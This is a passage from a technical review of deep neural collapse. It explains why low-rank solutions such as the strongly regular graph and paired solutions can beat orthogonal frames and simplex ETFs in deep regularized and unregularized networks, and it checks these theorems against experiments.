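| 13 | $(1,0,1,0)$ | $(0,0,1,-1,0,0)$ | $(0,0,1,0,0,0)$ |
| 24 | $(0,1,0,1)$ | $(0,0,-1,1,0,0)$ | $(0,0,0,1,0,0)$ |
| 14 | $(1,0,0,1)$ | $(0,0,0,0,1,-1)$ | $(0,0,0,0,1,0)$ |
| 23 | $(0,1,1,0)$ | $(0,0,0,0,-1,1)$ | $(0,0,0,0,0,1)$ |
| Rank | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The third column is the octahedron again. The second column is the same octahedron with the vector $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ added to every corner, which makes all the entries non-negative and adds one dimension. The entries in each row of $W_{L-1}$ sum to zero, so this matrix removes the added vector and lowers the rank from four to three. The last ReLU then restores the rank to six, which lets $W_L$ fit the six labels.

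The vectors for classes 12 and 34 add up to $(1,1,1,1)$, and so do those for 13 and 24, and those for 14 and 23. These equal sums give two linear relations among the six vectors, so only four are independent and the rank is four.

In the middle layers, the means of two classes are 60 degrees apart if the classes share a point and perpendicular otherwise, so DNC2 fails. DNC3 also fails, because the row $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ is 45 degrees from the nearest class mean.

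### Comparing the penalties

After the last ReLU, the features of the graph solution for six classes form an orthogonal frame. If these vectors have the same length $t$ as those of a fully collapsed network, the two networks can use the same $W_L$ and get the same fit. Their losses then differ only in the penalty for producing these features.

Take one example per class and let every penalty have strength $\lambda$. Choosing the best scales for the middle layers, as in the case of two classes, gives a penalty of

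$$\frac{L\lambda}{2}\,\big(P\,t^2\big)^{1/L}.$$

$P$ is a product with one factor for each step of the network. The first step combines $W_1$ with the free features, and its factor is the squared nuclear norm of the resulting class means, with entries scaled to 1.

| Step | Graph solution | Orthogonal frame |
|---|---|---|
| Free features and $W_1$ | $(\sqrt6+3\sqrt2)^2\approx44.8$ | $6^2=36$ |
| Each matrix from $W_2$ to $W_{L-2}$ | 4 | 6 |
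| $W_{L-1}$ | 6 | 6 |
| $P$ for $L=3$ | about 269 | 216 |
| $P$ for $L=4$ | about 1,075 | 1,296 |
| $P$ for $L=5$ | about 4,299 | 7,776 |

The graph solution has a larger norm penalty at the start, because the vector added to the octahedron makes the features larger. It has a smaller penalty for every matrix that only passes the features on, because a matrix that keeps four dimensions unchanged has a squared norm of 4, compared with 6 for one that keeps six.

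With $L=3$ there is no such matrix, and the penalty is 7.5% higher than for the frame. With $L=4$ there is one, and the penalty is 4.6% lower than for the frame, and with $L=5$ it is 11% lower. This calculation proves that for six classes the frame is not optimal from $L=4$ on. Unequal penalty strengths or more examples per class multiply both values by the same factor, so they don't change which is lower.

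### Ten classes

Five points give ten classes. The middle layers now have rank five, and $W_{L-1}$ has ten rows, each with $-\tfrac12$ for two of the points and $+\tfrac12$ for the other three. The row with its negative entries at points 1 and 2 gives $-1$ for class 12, 0 for the six classes that contain exactly one of these points, and 1 for classes 34, 35 and 45. After ReLU, each unit therefore responds to three classes, and each class activates three units.

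This raises the rank from five to ten, but the class means do not form an orthogonal frame. Classes 12 and 13 both activate the unit for 45, so their feature vectors have cosine $\tfrac13$ and an angle of about 71 degrees. Only classes that share no point have perpendicular feature vectors. The singular values of the class means are proportional to 3 (once), 2 (four times) and 1 (five times), so the condition number is 3. For ten classes, the graph solution therefore violates DNC2 in the last layer as well.

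The graph solution's unequal singular values help the fit. For $L=3$, the product $P$ is about 1,190 for the graph solution and 1,000 for the frame, so the regularization penalty for producing features of a given scale $t$ is 6% higher for the graph solution. But five of its ten singular values are larger than $t$, while all of the frame's equal $t$. Larger features allow a smaller $W_L$ and a closer fit, which outweighs the higher penalty.

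For general $r$, the inner products in the middle layers come from the triangular graph, which has one point for each class and joins two classes when their lines share an endpoint. Up to scale, the inner products form the matrix $2I_K+G$, where $G$ has a 1 for every joined pair and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of $G$ are $2(r-2)$ once, $r-4$ repeated $r-1$ times, and $-2$ repeated $r(r-3)/2$ times. Adding $2I_K$ raises each eigenvalue by 2, which turns every $-2$ into zero and leaves $r$ positive eigenvalues, so the rank is $r$. The triangular graph is strongly regular, meaning the number of common neighbours of two points depends only on whether they are joined, so Súkeník and colleagues call their construction the strongly regular graph (SRG) solution.

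Most class counts do not have the form $r(r-1)/2$. For these, Súkeník and colleagues use the graph solution for as many classes as possible and an orthogonal frame for the rest, in separate units. With eight classes, six would use the graph solution and two would use the frame. The total loss is still lower than with an orthogonal frame for all eight.

### How large the advantage is

Súkeník and colleagues also proved how the two losses compare when there are many classes:

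$$\frac{\mathcal L_{\text{graph}}}{\mathcal L_{\text{frame}}}=O\!\left(K^{\frac{3-L}{2(L+1)}}\right).$$

The theorem assumes that the frame's loss stays below 0.499, just under the loss of 0.5 for a network with all weights at zero. The penalties must therefore weaken as $K$ grows. The $O$ omits a constant that does not depend on $K$, so the formula gives the trend but not the ratio for any particular network. The paper's introduction leaves out the constant and presents the power of $K$ as the actual factor.

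For very weak penalties, the ratio follows from the costs above and the singular values of the last layer.

| Classes | Points | $L=3$ | $L=4$ | $L=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 1.06 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 990 | 45 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

With 990 classes, the power of $K$ alone would give a ratio of 0.50 for $L=4$ and 0.32 for $L=5$, so the constant factor is only slightly above 1 here. The exponent is small for moderate depths. At $L=4$ it is $-\tfrac1{10}$, so the number of classes has to grow about a thousandfold to halve the ratio.

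At $L=3$ the exponent is zero. Súkeník and colleagues say the gap between the two solutions is still large in this case when the number of classes $K$ is large. This does not follow from their formulas, because the ratio for the graph solution returns towards 1 as $K$ grows. Gradient descent can find other low-rank solutions, which may do better.

### Cases the theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that the frame is not optimal, but it doesn't identify the optimum. When Súkeník and colleagues ran gradient descent with $L=4$ and 6 or 15 classes, it found solutions very similar to the graph solution but with a slightly lower loss. They differed from the graph solution in the layer just before the last ReLU.

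They also used gradient descent to explore smaller cases. For $L\ge4$, it found low-rank solutions that beat the frame for every $K\ge3$. In the four-class solution, each class corresponds to a side of a square. The vectors for two classes have a positive inner product if their sides meet at a corner, and are perpendicular if their sides are opposite. For $L=3$, the search found nothing better than the frame up to $K=6$, and at $K=7$ it found a low-rank solution that was better by an extremely small margin. The search doesn't prove that the frame is optimal for $L=3$ and three to six classes, so that question remains open.

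For $L=2$, gradient descent always returned the frame. Súkeník and colleagues state that the frame is optimal in this case. They cite Tirer and Bruna, whose theorem requires a nuclear norm assumption for three or more classes.

### Why the features of a class still coincide

Low-rank bias does not favor variation among the features within a class, since that variation can add dimensions but not remove them. Súkeník and colleagues proved that the features entering $W_L$ are identical within each class at every global minimum, for any number of classes and layers.

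As in the proof for two classes, two different last-layer features $x$ and $y$ of the same class would give two optimal solutions with the same weights and one example per class, one containing $x$ and the other $y$. Two further steps lead to a contradiction:

1. *The features cannot differ only in length.* Without biases, doubling a free feature doubles all its later features and scores, so its length can vary independently of everything else. At the best length, the class contributes $(1-z)/(2K)$ to the objective, where $z$ is the score of the correct class. Both solutions have the same total and therefore the same $z$. If $x$ and $y$ point in the same direction, they must also have the same length.
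2. *They cannot differ in direction.* Both solutions use the same $W_L$, and the derivative of the objective with respect to $W_L$ is zero in both. The derivatives differ only in the contribution of this class, which is proportional to $ax^\top$ in one and $by^\top$ in the other, where $a$ and $b$ are the vectors of scores minus targets. So $ax^\top=by^\top$. The penalties prevent a perfect fit, so $a$ and $b$ are not zero, and $x$ and $y$ must point in the same direction.

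The second step works only for $W_L$. Every earlier matrix is followed by a ReLU, which has no derivative at zero, and at an optimal solution the input to a ReLU can be exactly zero. In the table for six classes, for each class, four of the six units have a value of exactly 0 before the last ReLU.

To get around this, Súkeník and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth function that differs from it only between 0 and a small number $\epsilon$. If every penalty is at most $1/(L+1)$, then at a global minimum any two features of the same class, in any layer, are at most

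$$\frac{6\,\epsilon\sqrt{D(L+1)}}{(L+1)^{L+1}\,\lambda_{H_1}\lambda_{W_1}\cdots\lambda_{W_L}\sqrt n}$$

apart, where $D$ is the largest layer width. The distance goes to zero with $\epsilon$, but the product of the penalties in the denominator makes the bound very loose. With $L=4$, 30 units per layer, 50 examples per class and penalties of 0.004, it is about three billion times $\epsilon$.

Nobody has proved that exact DNC1 holds in all layers for ReLU itself with many classes, but every solution found in the experiments by Súkeník and colleagues had it.

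### What gradient descent finds

Súkeník and colleagues first trained the model itself, then trained classifiers on real images. Each classifier had a 20-layer ResNet (ResNet20) as its backbone and a head of several fully connected layers without biases. All the runs in the table have ten classes, so an orthogonal frame would have rank 10.

| Network | What the penalties cover | Weight decay | Rank of the class means |
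|---|---|---|---|
| DUFM, $L=4$ | All weights and the free features | 0.004 | 5 to 8 in the middle layers |
| ResNet20 with a four-layer head, CIFAR-10 | The head's weights and the backbone's output | 0.005 (0.000005 for the output) | 5 to 6 in the middle layers |
| ResNet20 with a five-layer head, CIFAR-10 | All weights | 0.08 | 8 to 9 in the third layer |
| ResNet20 with a five-layer head, MNIST | All weights | 0.04 | 5 to 7 in the third layer |

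The DUFM had 30 units per layer and 50 examples per class, and the table summarises ten runs. From the costs above, the loss here is about 0.215 for the frame and 0.175 for the graph solution. The trained networks reached a loss below the frame's and close to the graph solution's. Within a run, all the middle layers had the same rank, and in a few runs the inner products between class means matched those of the graph solution exactly. As in the construction, the features entering the middle ReLUs had no negative entries, so only the last ReLU changed its input.

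This pattern held for up to five layers and 30 classes. In larger models the rank was low in the first layers and grew gradually over the last few. With 15 classes and $L=7$, the early layers had rank three, half the rank of the graph solution. The sixth layer had three dominant singular values and several small ones. Súkeník and colleagues could not tell whether the small ones would have vanished with training beyond 200,000 steps.

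In the first ResNet20 experiment, the penalties applied to the backbone's output and the head but not to the backbone's weights. This setup matches the DUFM closely, except that the backbone has to produce the features from photographs. All five runs reached a lower loss than the frame allows and showed DNC1 in the head. Gradient descent found the graph solution here too. The results on MNIST were similar.

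The last two rows are the most relevant to normal practice because they use ordinary weight decay, which penalizes all the weights and nothing else. DNC1 held in every layer of the head, but DNC2 did not, and on MNIST one of the solutions was the graph solution. On CIFAR-10 the rank deficit was small, and largest in the middle of the head. The effective rank, a smooth count of the significant singular values, was 8.96, 7.46, 6.88, 7.04 and 7.73 in the five layers.

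The last layer's singular values were also unequal, so its class means were not orthogonal. This is evidence against the frame in the layer where researchers first observed neural collapse. However, no one has proved that the frame is suboptimal in that layer, and the graph solution for six classes has an orthogonal last layer.

### When training still finds the frame

The theorem applies to any positive weight decay and any width of at least $K$, but weight decay and width both strongly affect which solution gradient descent reaches.

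Stronger weight decay led to lower rank. In the DUFM with 15 classes and $L=4$, training sometimes reached the orthogonal frame when weight decay was very small, but never when it was very large. The ResNet20 heads showed the same trend. On MNIST, low-rank solutions were easy to reach and the frame was hard to reach. On CIFAR-10, the class means lost rank only under high weight decay.

Wider layers made the frame more likely. With ten classes and $L=4$, narrow models usually ended at low rank, while wide ones tended strongly towards the frame. Because the frame has a higher loss than the low-rank solutions, the wider models ended training with a worse value of the objective. This is surprising, since a wide network can copy any narrow one by setting the extra units to zero. Greater width also made the frame more likely in the experiments with two classes, where it is the best solution. Garrod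 and colleagues likewise found, in a linear model trained without weight decay, that greater width pushes randomly initialised networks towards higher rank.

The learning rate had a weaker effect. Higher rates tended to give lower ranks in the DUFM and in the ResNet20 heads with model-like penalties, though the head results come from only two or three runs per setting. With ordinary weight decay, there was no clear relation because training diverged when the rate was too high.

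Súkeník and colleagues conclude that when training does produce the frame, it is because of the optimisation procedure and not because the frame is globally optimal. The next section covers Garrod and Keating's later explanation, which is based on the shape of the loss surface.

The graph solution's class means do not form an orthogonal frame, and centring them does not give a simplex ETF. For ten classes, the centred means in the middle layers have cosines of $\tfrac16$ and $-\tfrac23$, while every pair in a simplex ETF has a cosine of $-\tfrac19$. In ordinary classifiers, Rangamani and colleagues and Parker and colleagues found that the cosines became more uniform towards the output, so the deepest layers of their networks were probably not close to the graph solution. They also used far weaker weight decay, and most of their networks had no added head.

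*Unpacking Softmax* (2025) objects that experiments in this line of work add extra layers to a standard backbone and use high weight decay, and that they measure rank before ReLU, which can raise the rank again. The first objection is fair, especially for CIFAR-10, where the weight decay of 0.08 was 160 times the value Rangamani and colleagues typically used. The second applies only to the last ReLU. In the middle layers of the trained heads, the features had no negative entries, so their rank was the same before and after ReLU.

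The proof also depends on the architecture. In the DUFM, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) shows that last-layer collapse can be optimal again in networks with skip connections, which also carry a layer's input past it. The ResNet20 experiments do not contradict this, because the low rank appeared in the head and the skip connections were all in the backbone.

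## Many classes trained with cross-entropy and weight decay

With squared error, low-rank solutions beat the orthogonal frame only in networks with ReLU. With cross-entropy, they can beat deep neural collapse even when every layer is linear. Garrod and Keating proved that no collapsed solution is optimal in the linear model when $L=2$ and $K\ge6$, or when $L\ge3$ and $K\ge4$. They chose this model because linear layers are easier to analyse, and converting scores into probabilities still provides enough nonlinearity for low-rank solutions to exist.

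This section uses the deep unconstrained features model without ReLU or biases. Every layer has at least $K$ units, and the same penalty strength $\lambda$ applies to all weight matrices and the free features. "Collapsed" has the weaker meaning from the first section, so DNC2 here requires only that the centred class means form a simplex ETF. In this linear model, the uncentred means of a collapsed solution sum to zero, so they span only $K-1$ dimensions at every layer, too few for an orthogonal frame.

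An orthogonal frame would do worse than the simplex ETF. The orthogonal frame's scores $\alpha I_K$ and the simplex ETF's scores $\alpha(I_K-\tfrac1K\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top)$ both put the correct class $\alpha$ above every other, but the first matrix has $K$ singular values equal to $\alpha$ and the second has only $K-1$. The question in this setting is whether another structure does better than the simplex ETF.

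### Two dimensions are enough to classify

Squared error needs scores of rank $K$ for a close fit. Cross-entropy only needs the correct class to have the highest score, because multiplying all the scores by a large enough number then makes the loss as small as desired. Garrod and Keating call a score matrix diagonally superior if the largest entry in each column is the one for the correct class.

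A matrix of rank two can give the correct class the highest score for any number of classes. Suppose each class $c$ has its own unit vector $x_c$ in a plane, and the score of class $j$ on an example of class $c$ is $x_j\cdot x_c$. This score is 1 when $j=c$ and less than 1 otherwise. Rank one is enough only for two classes, because all the score vectors are then multiples of a single vector, and the highest score is always at that vector's largest entry or, for negative multiples, at its smallest.

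With so few dimensions, the gaps between scores are small. Among ten directions in a plane, two must be within 36 degrees of each other, which leaves a gap of at most 0.19 between their scores. The network has to scale the scores up to compensate. Depth limits the resulting increase in the penalty, which grows as the scale to the power $2/(L+1)$. Making the scores ten times larger multiplies the penalty by 10 when $L=1$, but by only about 1.6 when $L=9$.

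### Putting the classes in pairs

The proof uses a less extreme solution of rank $K/2$. Take an even number of classes and one example per class. At every critical point, meaning a point where all derivatives of the loss are zero, neighbouring matrices are balanced and share the same singular values. The loss then depends only on the score matrix $Z$ and its singular values $s_k$:

$$\mathcal L(Z)=g(Z)+\frac{L+1}{2}\,\lambda\sum_k s_k^{2/(L+1)},$$

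where $g$ is the average cross-entropy.

Now group the classes into pairs. On an example of class 1, let the correct score be $\alpha$, the score of its partner $-\alpha$, and all the others 0. The score matrix consists of $K/2$ blocks along the diagonal,

$$\alpha\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with zeros elsewhere. For six classes this is the octahedron from the previous section. With squared error, the network needed a ReLU to turn it into six perpendicular vectors, whereas cross-entropy can use it directly. The class means in every hidden layer have the same shape, with partners at opposite ends of $K/2$ perpendicular axes. Their cosines are $-1$ and 0, so they do not form a simplex ETF when there are more than two classes.

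The fit of the two solutions at the same scale $\alpha$ is

$$g_{\text{simplex}}=\log\big(1+(K-1)e^{-\alpha}\big),\qquad g_{\text{paired}}=\log\big(1+(K-2)e^{-\alpha}+e^{-2\alpha}\big).$$

The paired solution fits better for every $\alpha>0$, because the score of the partner class is $2\alpha$ below the correct one instead of $\alpha$.

The penalties also differ. The simplex ETF has $K-1$ singular values equal to $\alpha$, and the paired solution has $K/2$ equal to $2\alpha$. After dividing out the common factor $\alpha^{2/(L+1)}$, the penalty is $K-1$ for the simplex ETF and $\tfrac K2\,2^{2/(L+1)}$ for the paired solution.

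| Classes | Simplex ETF, any $L$ | Paired, $L=1$ | Paired, $L=2$ | Paired, $L=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.17 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 5 | 6 | 4.76 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 7.94 | 7.07 |

With one weight matrix, the paired solution always has a larger penalty than the simplex ETF, which is consistent with the proof by Zhu and colleagues that the simplex ETF is optimal in that case. The paired solution has the smaller penalty from six classes on with two matrices, and from four classes on with three. In those cases, it has a lower loss than the simplex ETF at every scale, including the simplex ETF's best scale, which proves the theorem for even $K$. For odd $K$, Garrod and Keating leave one class without a partner, and the condition on the penalties is the same. Having more examples per class multiplies both penalties by the same factor.

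For ten classes, $L=3$, one example per class and $\lambda=0.005$, the lowest loss is about 0.242 for the simplex ETF and 0.192 for the paired solution. Most of the difference comes from the penalty.

The thresholds are sufficient but not necessary, as the case of four classes with $L=2$ shows. The paired solution fits better than the simplex ETF but has a slightly higher penalty. At $\lambda=0.02$ the better fit outweighs the penalty, and the paired solution has the lower loss (0.276 against 0.278). At $\lambda=0.001$ the simplex ETF has the lower loss (0.0189 against 0.0192). With three classes, the simplex ETF already has rank two, and no solution that classifies all three can have lower rank.

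Dang and colleagues had stated the opposite result in an appendix to their 2023 paper, that every global minimum has a simplex ETF for any number of linear layers. Their model has a bias in the last layer, but this does not explain the disagreement, because at their optimum the bias adds the same number to every score. Garrod and Keating trace the error to the proof, which bounds the loss from below by a function of the singular values of the free features and shows that only a collapsed solution can meet the bound. But that function can reach its minimum at singular values that no simplex ETF has, and the paired solution gives a lower value of the function than the best simplex ETF does. The argument works for $L=1$ because the bound then depends only on the total size of the weights, and a simplex ETF can have any total size.

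### As the number of layers grows

The paired solution halves the rank, and its penalty can never fall below about half that of the simplex ETF. Deeper models favour still lower ranks. Garrod and Keating proved that any score matrix does worse than any diagonally superior matrix of lower rank if $L$ is large enough. Multiplying the lower-rank matrix by a large enough constant makes all its score gaps larger than those of the higher-rank matrix, so it fits better at every scale. As $L$ increases, the sums $\sum_k s_k^{2/(L+1)}$ approach the two ranks, and the constant's effect on the penalty vanishes.

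A further theorem describes the optimum itself, and the outcome depends on how $\lambda$ changes with depth:

- If $L\lambda$ grows without limit, as it does for a fixed $\lambda$, all the singular values of the optimal scores are zero or shrink towards zero faster than exponentially in $L$. The penalty on any useful solution eventually exceeds $\log K$, the loss of a network that outputs zero.
- If $L\lambda$ goes to zero, the optimal network classifies every training example correctly once $L$ is large enough. Relative to the total size of the score matrix, at most two singular values stay non-negligible for three or more classes. The rest are zero or shrink at least exponentially with depth.

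The limit of two is the smallest rank that can classify the examples, so it does not grow with the number of classes. A simplex ETF for 1,000 classes, by contrast, has 999 equal singular values.

This theorem implies little about heads of ordinary depth. In the proof, the small singular values are at most a fraction $(3/4)^{(L+1)/2}$ of the total size. This fraction is still 0.24 for $L=9$, and the bound holds only beyond some unspecified depth.

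Both results extend to classes of unequal size. Garrod and Keating also considered datasets whose large classes all have one size and whose small classes all have another. They proved that the natural counterpart of the simplex ETF is not optimal for four or more classes if the model is deep enough and weight decay is weak enough. They again give no explicit depth.

### Adding ReLU

The paired solution has negative entries, which ReLU would remove. Garrod and Keating therefore add a positive constant to the hidden features and remove it in the last weight matrix, much as in the graph solution of Súkeník and colleagues. With six classes, the features of class 1 become $(2,0,1,1,1,1)$ and those of its partner $(0,2,1,1,1,1)$. The rank rises to $K/2+1$ and the penalty with it, so the theorem needs more classes and layers. No collapsed solution is optimal for $K\ge10$ and $L\ge5$, or for $K\ge16$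 and $L=4$. (The theorem as printed requires more than 16 classes in the second case, but its proof covers 16.)

For this result, Garrod and Keating assume that ReLU never decreases the ratio $\|\mu_G\|/\|M-\mu_G\mathbf 1^\top\|_F$ in a collapsed solution. This ratio is the length of the global mean divided by the size of the centred class means. In the three-class example from the first section, the class means sum to zero before ReLU, so the ratio starts at 0, and ReLU raises it to about 0.41.

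The assumption excludes networks that start with a very long global mean and shorten it layer by layer. Their early-layer features would be nearly rank one, plus a small simplex ETF, and might avoid part of the penalty on rank. Garrod and Keating saw no such networks in their experiments and suspect that ReLU makes them impossible, but they have not proved it.

Under the assumption, a collapsed ReLU network cannot have a lower loss than the best collapsed linear network, so a low-rank solution that beats the linear network also beats every collapsed ReLU network. This comparison is demanding, so the thresholds are probably higher than necessary. With ten classes and only three weight matrices, gradient descent on the ReLU model found a low-rank solution with a lower loss than the best collapsed linear network.

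### Why training still finds collapse

If a simplex ETF is not optimal, its frequent appearance in trained networks needs another explanation. Part of that explanation is that training can get stuck at one. Garrod and Keating proved that when weight decay is weak enough, the linear model has collapsed critical points where the loss does not curve downward in any direction.

The scale $\alpha$ of a collapsed critical point has to satisfy

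$$\lambda\,n^{1/(L+1)}=\frac{\alpha^{(L-1)/(L+1)}}{K-1+e^{\alpha}} .$$

For small $\lambda$ this equation has two solutions. In the example with ten classes, $L=3$ and $\lambda=0.005$, they are about 0.0025 and 6.19. The first is almost the zero network. The second grows without limit as $\lambda$ goes to zero, and the theorem about curvature applies to it, so it is either a local minimum or a degenerate saddle, where any way down is too flat to show up in the second derivatives. Gradient descent has difficulty leaving either. Zhu and colleagues proved that with one weight matrix every critical point other than the global minima has a direction of downward curvature, so this cannot happen there.

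Training can also stop at the low-rank solutions, so the theorem doesn't explain why collapse should be the more common outcome. To explain this, Garrod and Keating consider the layer width $d$ and count how many different weights produce the same scores.

The class means in one layer are like a rigid body that occupies $r$ of the $d$ dimensions. Rotating this body and undoing the rotation in the next weight matrix changes the weights but not the loss. The body can rotate in $rd-\tfrac12r(r+1)$ independent ways. For example, a triangle in three-dimensional space ($r=2$, $d=3$) can rotate in three independent ways. A model with $L$ weight matrices has $L$ layers of features, so the total is $L$ times this number.

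| Ten classes, per layer | $d=10$ | $d=64$ | Growth per added unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex ETF, $r=9$ | 45 | 531 | 9 |
| Paired solution, $r=5$ | 35 | 305 | 5 |

As the width increases, the dimension of the set of collapsed solutions grows faster than that of the set of solutions with any lower rank $r$, and the ratio of the two dimensions tends to $(K-1)/r$.

Garrod and Keating's published count differs from this one. For solutions with equal singular values, they count only the choice of the subspace that the class means span, which gives $r(d-r)$. They omit rotations within the subspace, such as turning the triangle in its own plane, although these also change the weights. In their theorem, the collapsed set is therefore smaller than the low-rank set at $d=K$ and larger only in wider networks. With the rotations included, the collapsed set is larger at every width. The limit is the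 same, but there is no longer a crossover, which was the part of the theorem that best matched the rarity of collapse in narrow networks.

Garrod and Keating acknowledge that the step from this count to the outcome of training is heuristic. The outcome of gradient descent depends on how many starting points lead to each kind of solution, and the dimension of a set of solutions does not determine that. Rotating the starting weights only rotates the end point, so a shape does not become more likely just because it has more rotated copies. Garrod and Keating note that training still finds low-rank solutions at widths where the collapsed set is larger, and they expect the size of the basins around the solutions to matter too.

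They also checked whether collapsed solutions are flatter, since training might settle more easily in a flat region. For an even number of classes, they compared the overall size of the second derivatives at a simplex ETF and at the paired solution. Both sizes go to zero as $\lambda$ does, and their ratio approaches a constant, so neither solution becomes arbitrarily flatter than the other.

Weak weight decay also means that leaving a collapsed solution lowers the loss very little. The losses of the paired and simplex solutions both go to zero with $\lambda$, so the absolute difference between them vanishes. The relative difference remains, and for ten classes and $L=3$ the paired loss approaches about 79% of the simplex loss.

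In a later paper, covered in the next section, Garrod and colleagues replace the count of solutions with an argument about the first steps of training in wide networks.

### Experiments

In the linear model, gradient descent from random starting values rarely reached a collapsed solution when the layers were narrow. Over ten runs per setting, the proportion of collapsed runs and the average rank both rose with width and tended to rise as weight decay became weaker. Solutions with ranks between 5 and 9 were mixtures, in which some classes formed a smaller simplex ETF and the rest were in pairs. Súkeník and colleagues had found the same two trends with squared error and ReLU, so the trends do not depend on the loss or the nonlinearity.

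Garrod and Keating ran image experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a 20-layer ResNet as the backbone and fully connected layers of 64 units as the head. They first penalised the backbone's output and the head's weights, as in the model. With three linear layers in the head, the loss fell below the minimum for a collapsed solution. The trained solution had four singular values above $10^{-6}$ on MNIST and three on CIFAR-10, whereas the paired solution has five and a simplex ETF has nine. With a ReLU head and $L=4$, the trained networks again had low rank and a loss below the minimum for a collapsed solution on both datasets, although the theorem for ReLU does not cover ten classes at that depth.

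Garrod and Keating then applied ordinary weight decay of 0.01 to every weight in the backbone and the head, with $L=3$. The features in the head had low rank on both datasets, and the average scores of the classes did not form a simplex ETF. This weight decay was still twenty times what Rangamani and colleagues typically used. Garrod and Keating mostly show a single run per setting, which they describe as representative at high weight decay. These runs show that training can reach a better solution than collapse, but they do not measure how often it does so at the usual strengths of weight decay.

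## Cross-entropy training without weight decay

In the previous two sections, low-rank solutions beat deep neural collapse because they incur a smaller weight-decay penalty. Garrod and colleagues removed all the penalties from the linear deep unconstrained features model with cross-entropy. Collapse again means that the centred class means form a simplex ETF. They found that it is still not optimal in general, because depth alone is enough to favour lower ranks.

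Without weight decay, the loss has no minimum, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss. This is true whether the class means form a simplex ETF, an orthogonal frame, the paired solution or one of many other shapes, so the shape that appears depends on the path that gradient descent takes. Researchers call gradient descent's tendency to reach some shapes rather than others its implicit bias.

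### Why training increases the margin

The margin of a classifier is the smallest gap, over all training examples, between the score of the correct class and any other score. When the scores are large, the examples with the smallest gap contribute almost all of the loss, which is then roughly proportional to $e^{-\text{margin}}$. Because the model is a product of $L+1$ matrices, multiplying every matrix by $c$ multiplies the margin by $c^{L+1}$. Comparing shapes fairly therefore requires the normalised margin, which is the margin after rescaling the weights to a fixed total size.

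Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that training tends to increase the normalised margin. Their theorem applies to gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) on networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, including ReLU networks without biases. Once the total loss is below $\log 2$, the network classifies every training example correctly, and from then on a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases.

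They also showed which directions the weights can approach. For the linear model, the relevant problem is to minimise

$$\|H_1\|_F^2+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|W_l\|_F^2$$

while keeping the correct score at least 1 above every other score. The weights approach directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for an optimum of this problem, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Such a point can be a global optimum, a local optimum or a saddle point.

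The formula for products of matrices gives $(L+1)\sum_k s_k^{2/(L+1)}$ as the smallest sum of squares that produces a score matrix with singular values $s_k$. This is the weight-decay penalty from the previous section, up to a constant. The paired solution therefore beats the simplex ETF in the same cases as before, when $L=2$ and $K\ge6$ or when $L\ge3$ and $K\ge4$.

An orthogonal frame is not a local optimum, because shrinking the component common to all its scores lowers the sum of squares without changing the differences between them.

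The simplex ETF, by contrast, is a local optimum at every depth. All its gaps are equal, so every constraint holds with equality. A small change that widens some of the gaps raises the sum of squares in proportion to its size. The only changes that leave every gap unchanged add the same number to all $K$ scores of an example, which raises the sum by either enlarging an existing singular value or creating a new one. Late in training, a network close to a simplex ETF can therefore stay there even though better solutions exist further away. With a single weight matrix, there is no better solution, because every other KKT point is a saddle.

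Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that every weight matrix of a deep linear network approaches rank one on linearly separable two-class data. A simplex ETF for two classes also has rank one, so low rank and collapse coincide, and the conflict between them does not appear in earlier work on two classes.

### How depth favours low rank

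Take one example per class and scale every matrix in the model, including the free features, to a Frobenius norm of 1. If a matrix has $r$ equal singular values, each of them is $r^{-1/2}$. Under gradient flow, the difference $W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}-W_lW_l^\top$ stays constant while the weights grow, so neighbouring matrices become balanced after rescaling. Multiplying $L+1$ balanced matrices gives scores with $r$ singular values of $r^{-(L+1)/2}$, and the norm of the score matrix is

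$$\sqrt r\cdot r^{-(L+1)/2}=r^{-L/2}.$$

A simplex ETF has $r=K-1$, so its score matrix has norm $(K-1)^{-L/2}$. For ten classes and $L=5$, this is about 0.0041, compared with 0.177 for a rank-two solution. The rank-two solution's scores are therefore about 43 times as large for the same total weight size.

But the low-rank solution has smaller angles. The smallest gap between ten unit vectors on a circle is at most 0.19, whereas every gap in a simplex ETF of ten unit vectors is $1+\tfrac19$, about 1.11. When the two score matrices have equal norm, the simplex ETF's margin is about 12 times larger. At $L=5$, the factor of 43 in favor of the low-rank solution outweighs this.

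The next table combines the two effects for ten classes. It gives each shape's margin divided by the margin of the simplex ETF with the same total weight size.

| $L$ | Orthogonal frame | Paired solution | Regular ten-sided polygon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 1.21 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.92 | 3.48 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 12.7 | 150 |

The orthogonal frame falls behind the simplex ETF as depth grows because it has one more singular value. Among these shapes, the best has rank nine at $L=1$, five at $L=2$ and $L=3$, and two from $L=5$ on. Other shapes can do better. At $L=5$, two parallel regular pentagons in three dimensions reach about 3.73 if the ten vectors spread evenly over the three dimensions.

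In simulations with ten classes and 100 units per layer, the average effective rank of the trained scores fell as $L$ increased, but the outcome varied between runs. At $L=3$, Garrod and colleagues show one network that ended near a simplex ETF, with an effective rank of 8.9, and another with an effective rank of 4.3.

### Regular polygons and softmax codes

As $L$ goes to infinity, the best solutions have rank two, the lowest rank that can classify three or more classes. For a rank-two matrix, the sum $\sum_k s_k^{2/(L+1)}$ is then about $2+\tfrac{2}{L+1}\sum_k\log s_k$, so minimizing it favours the matrix with the smallest product of nonzero singular values.

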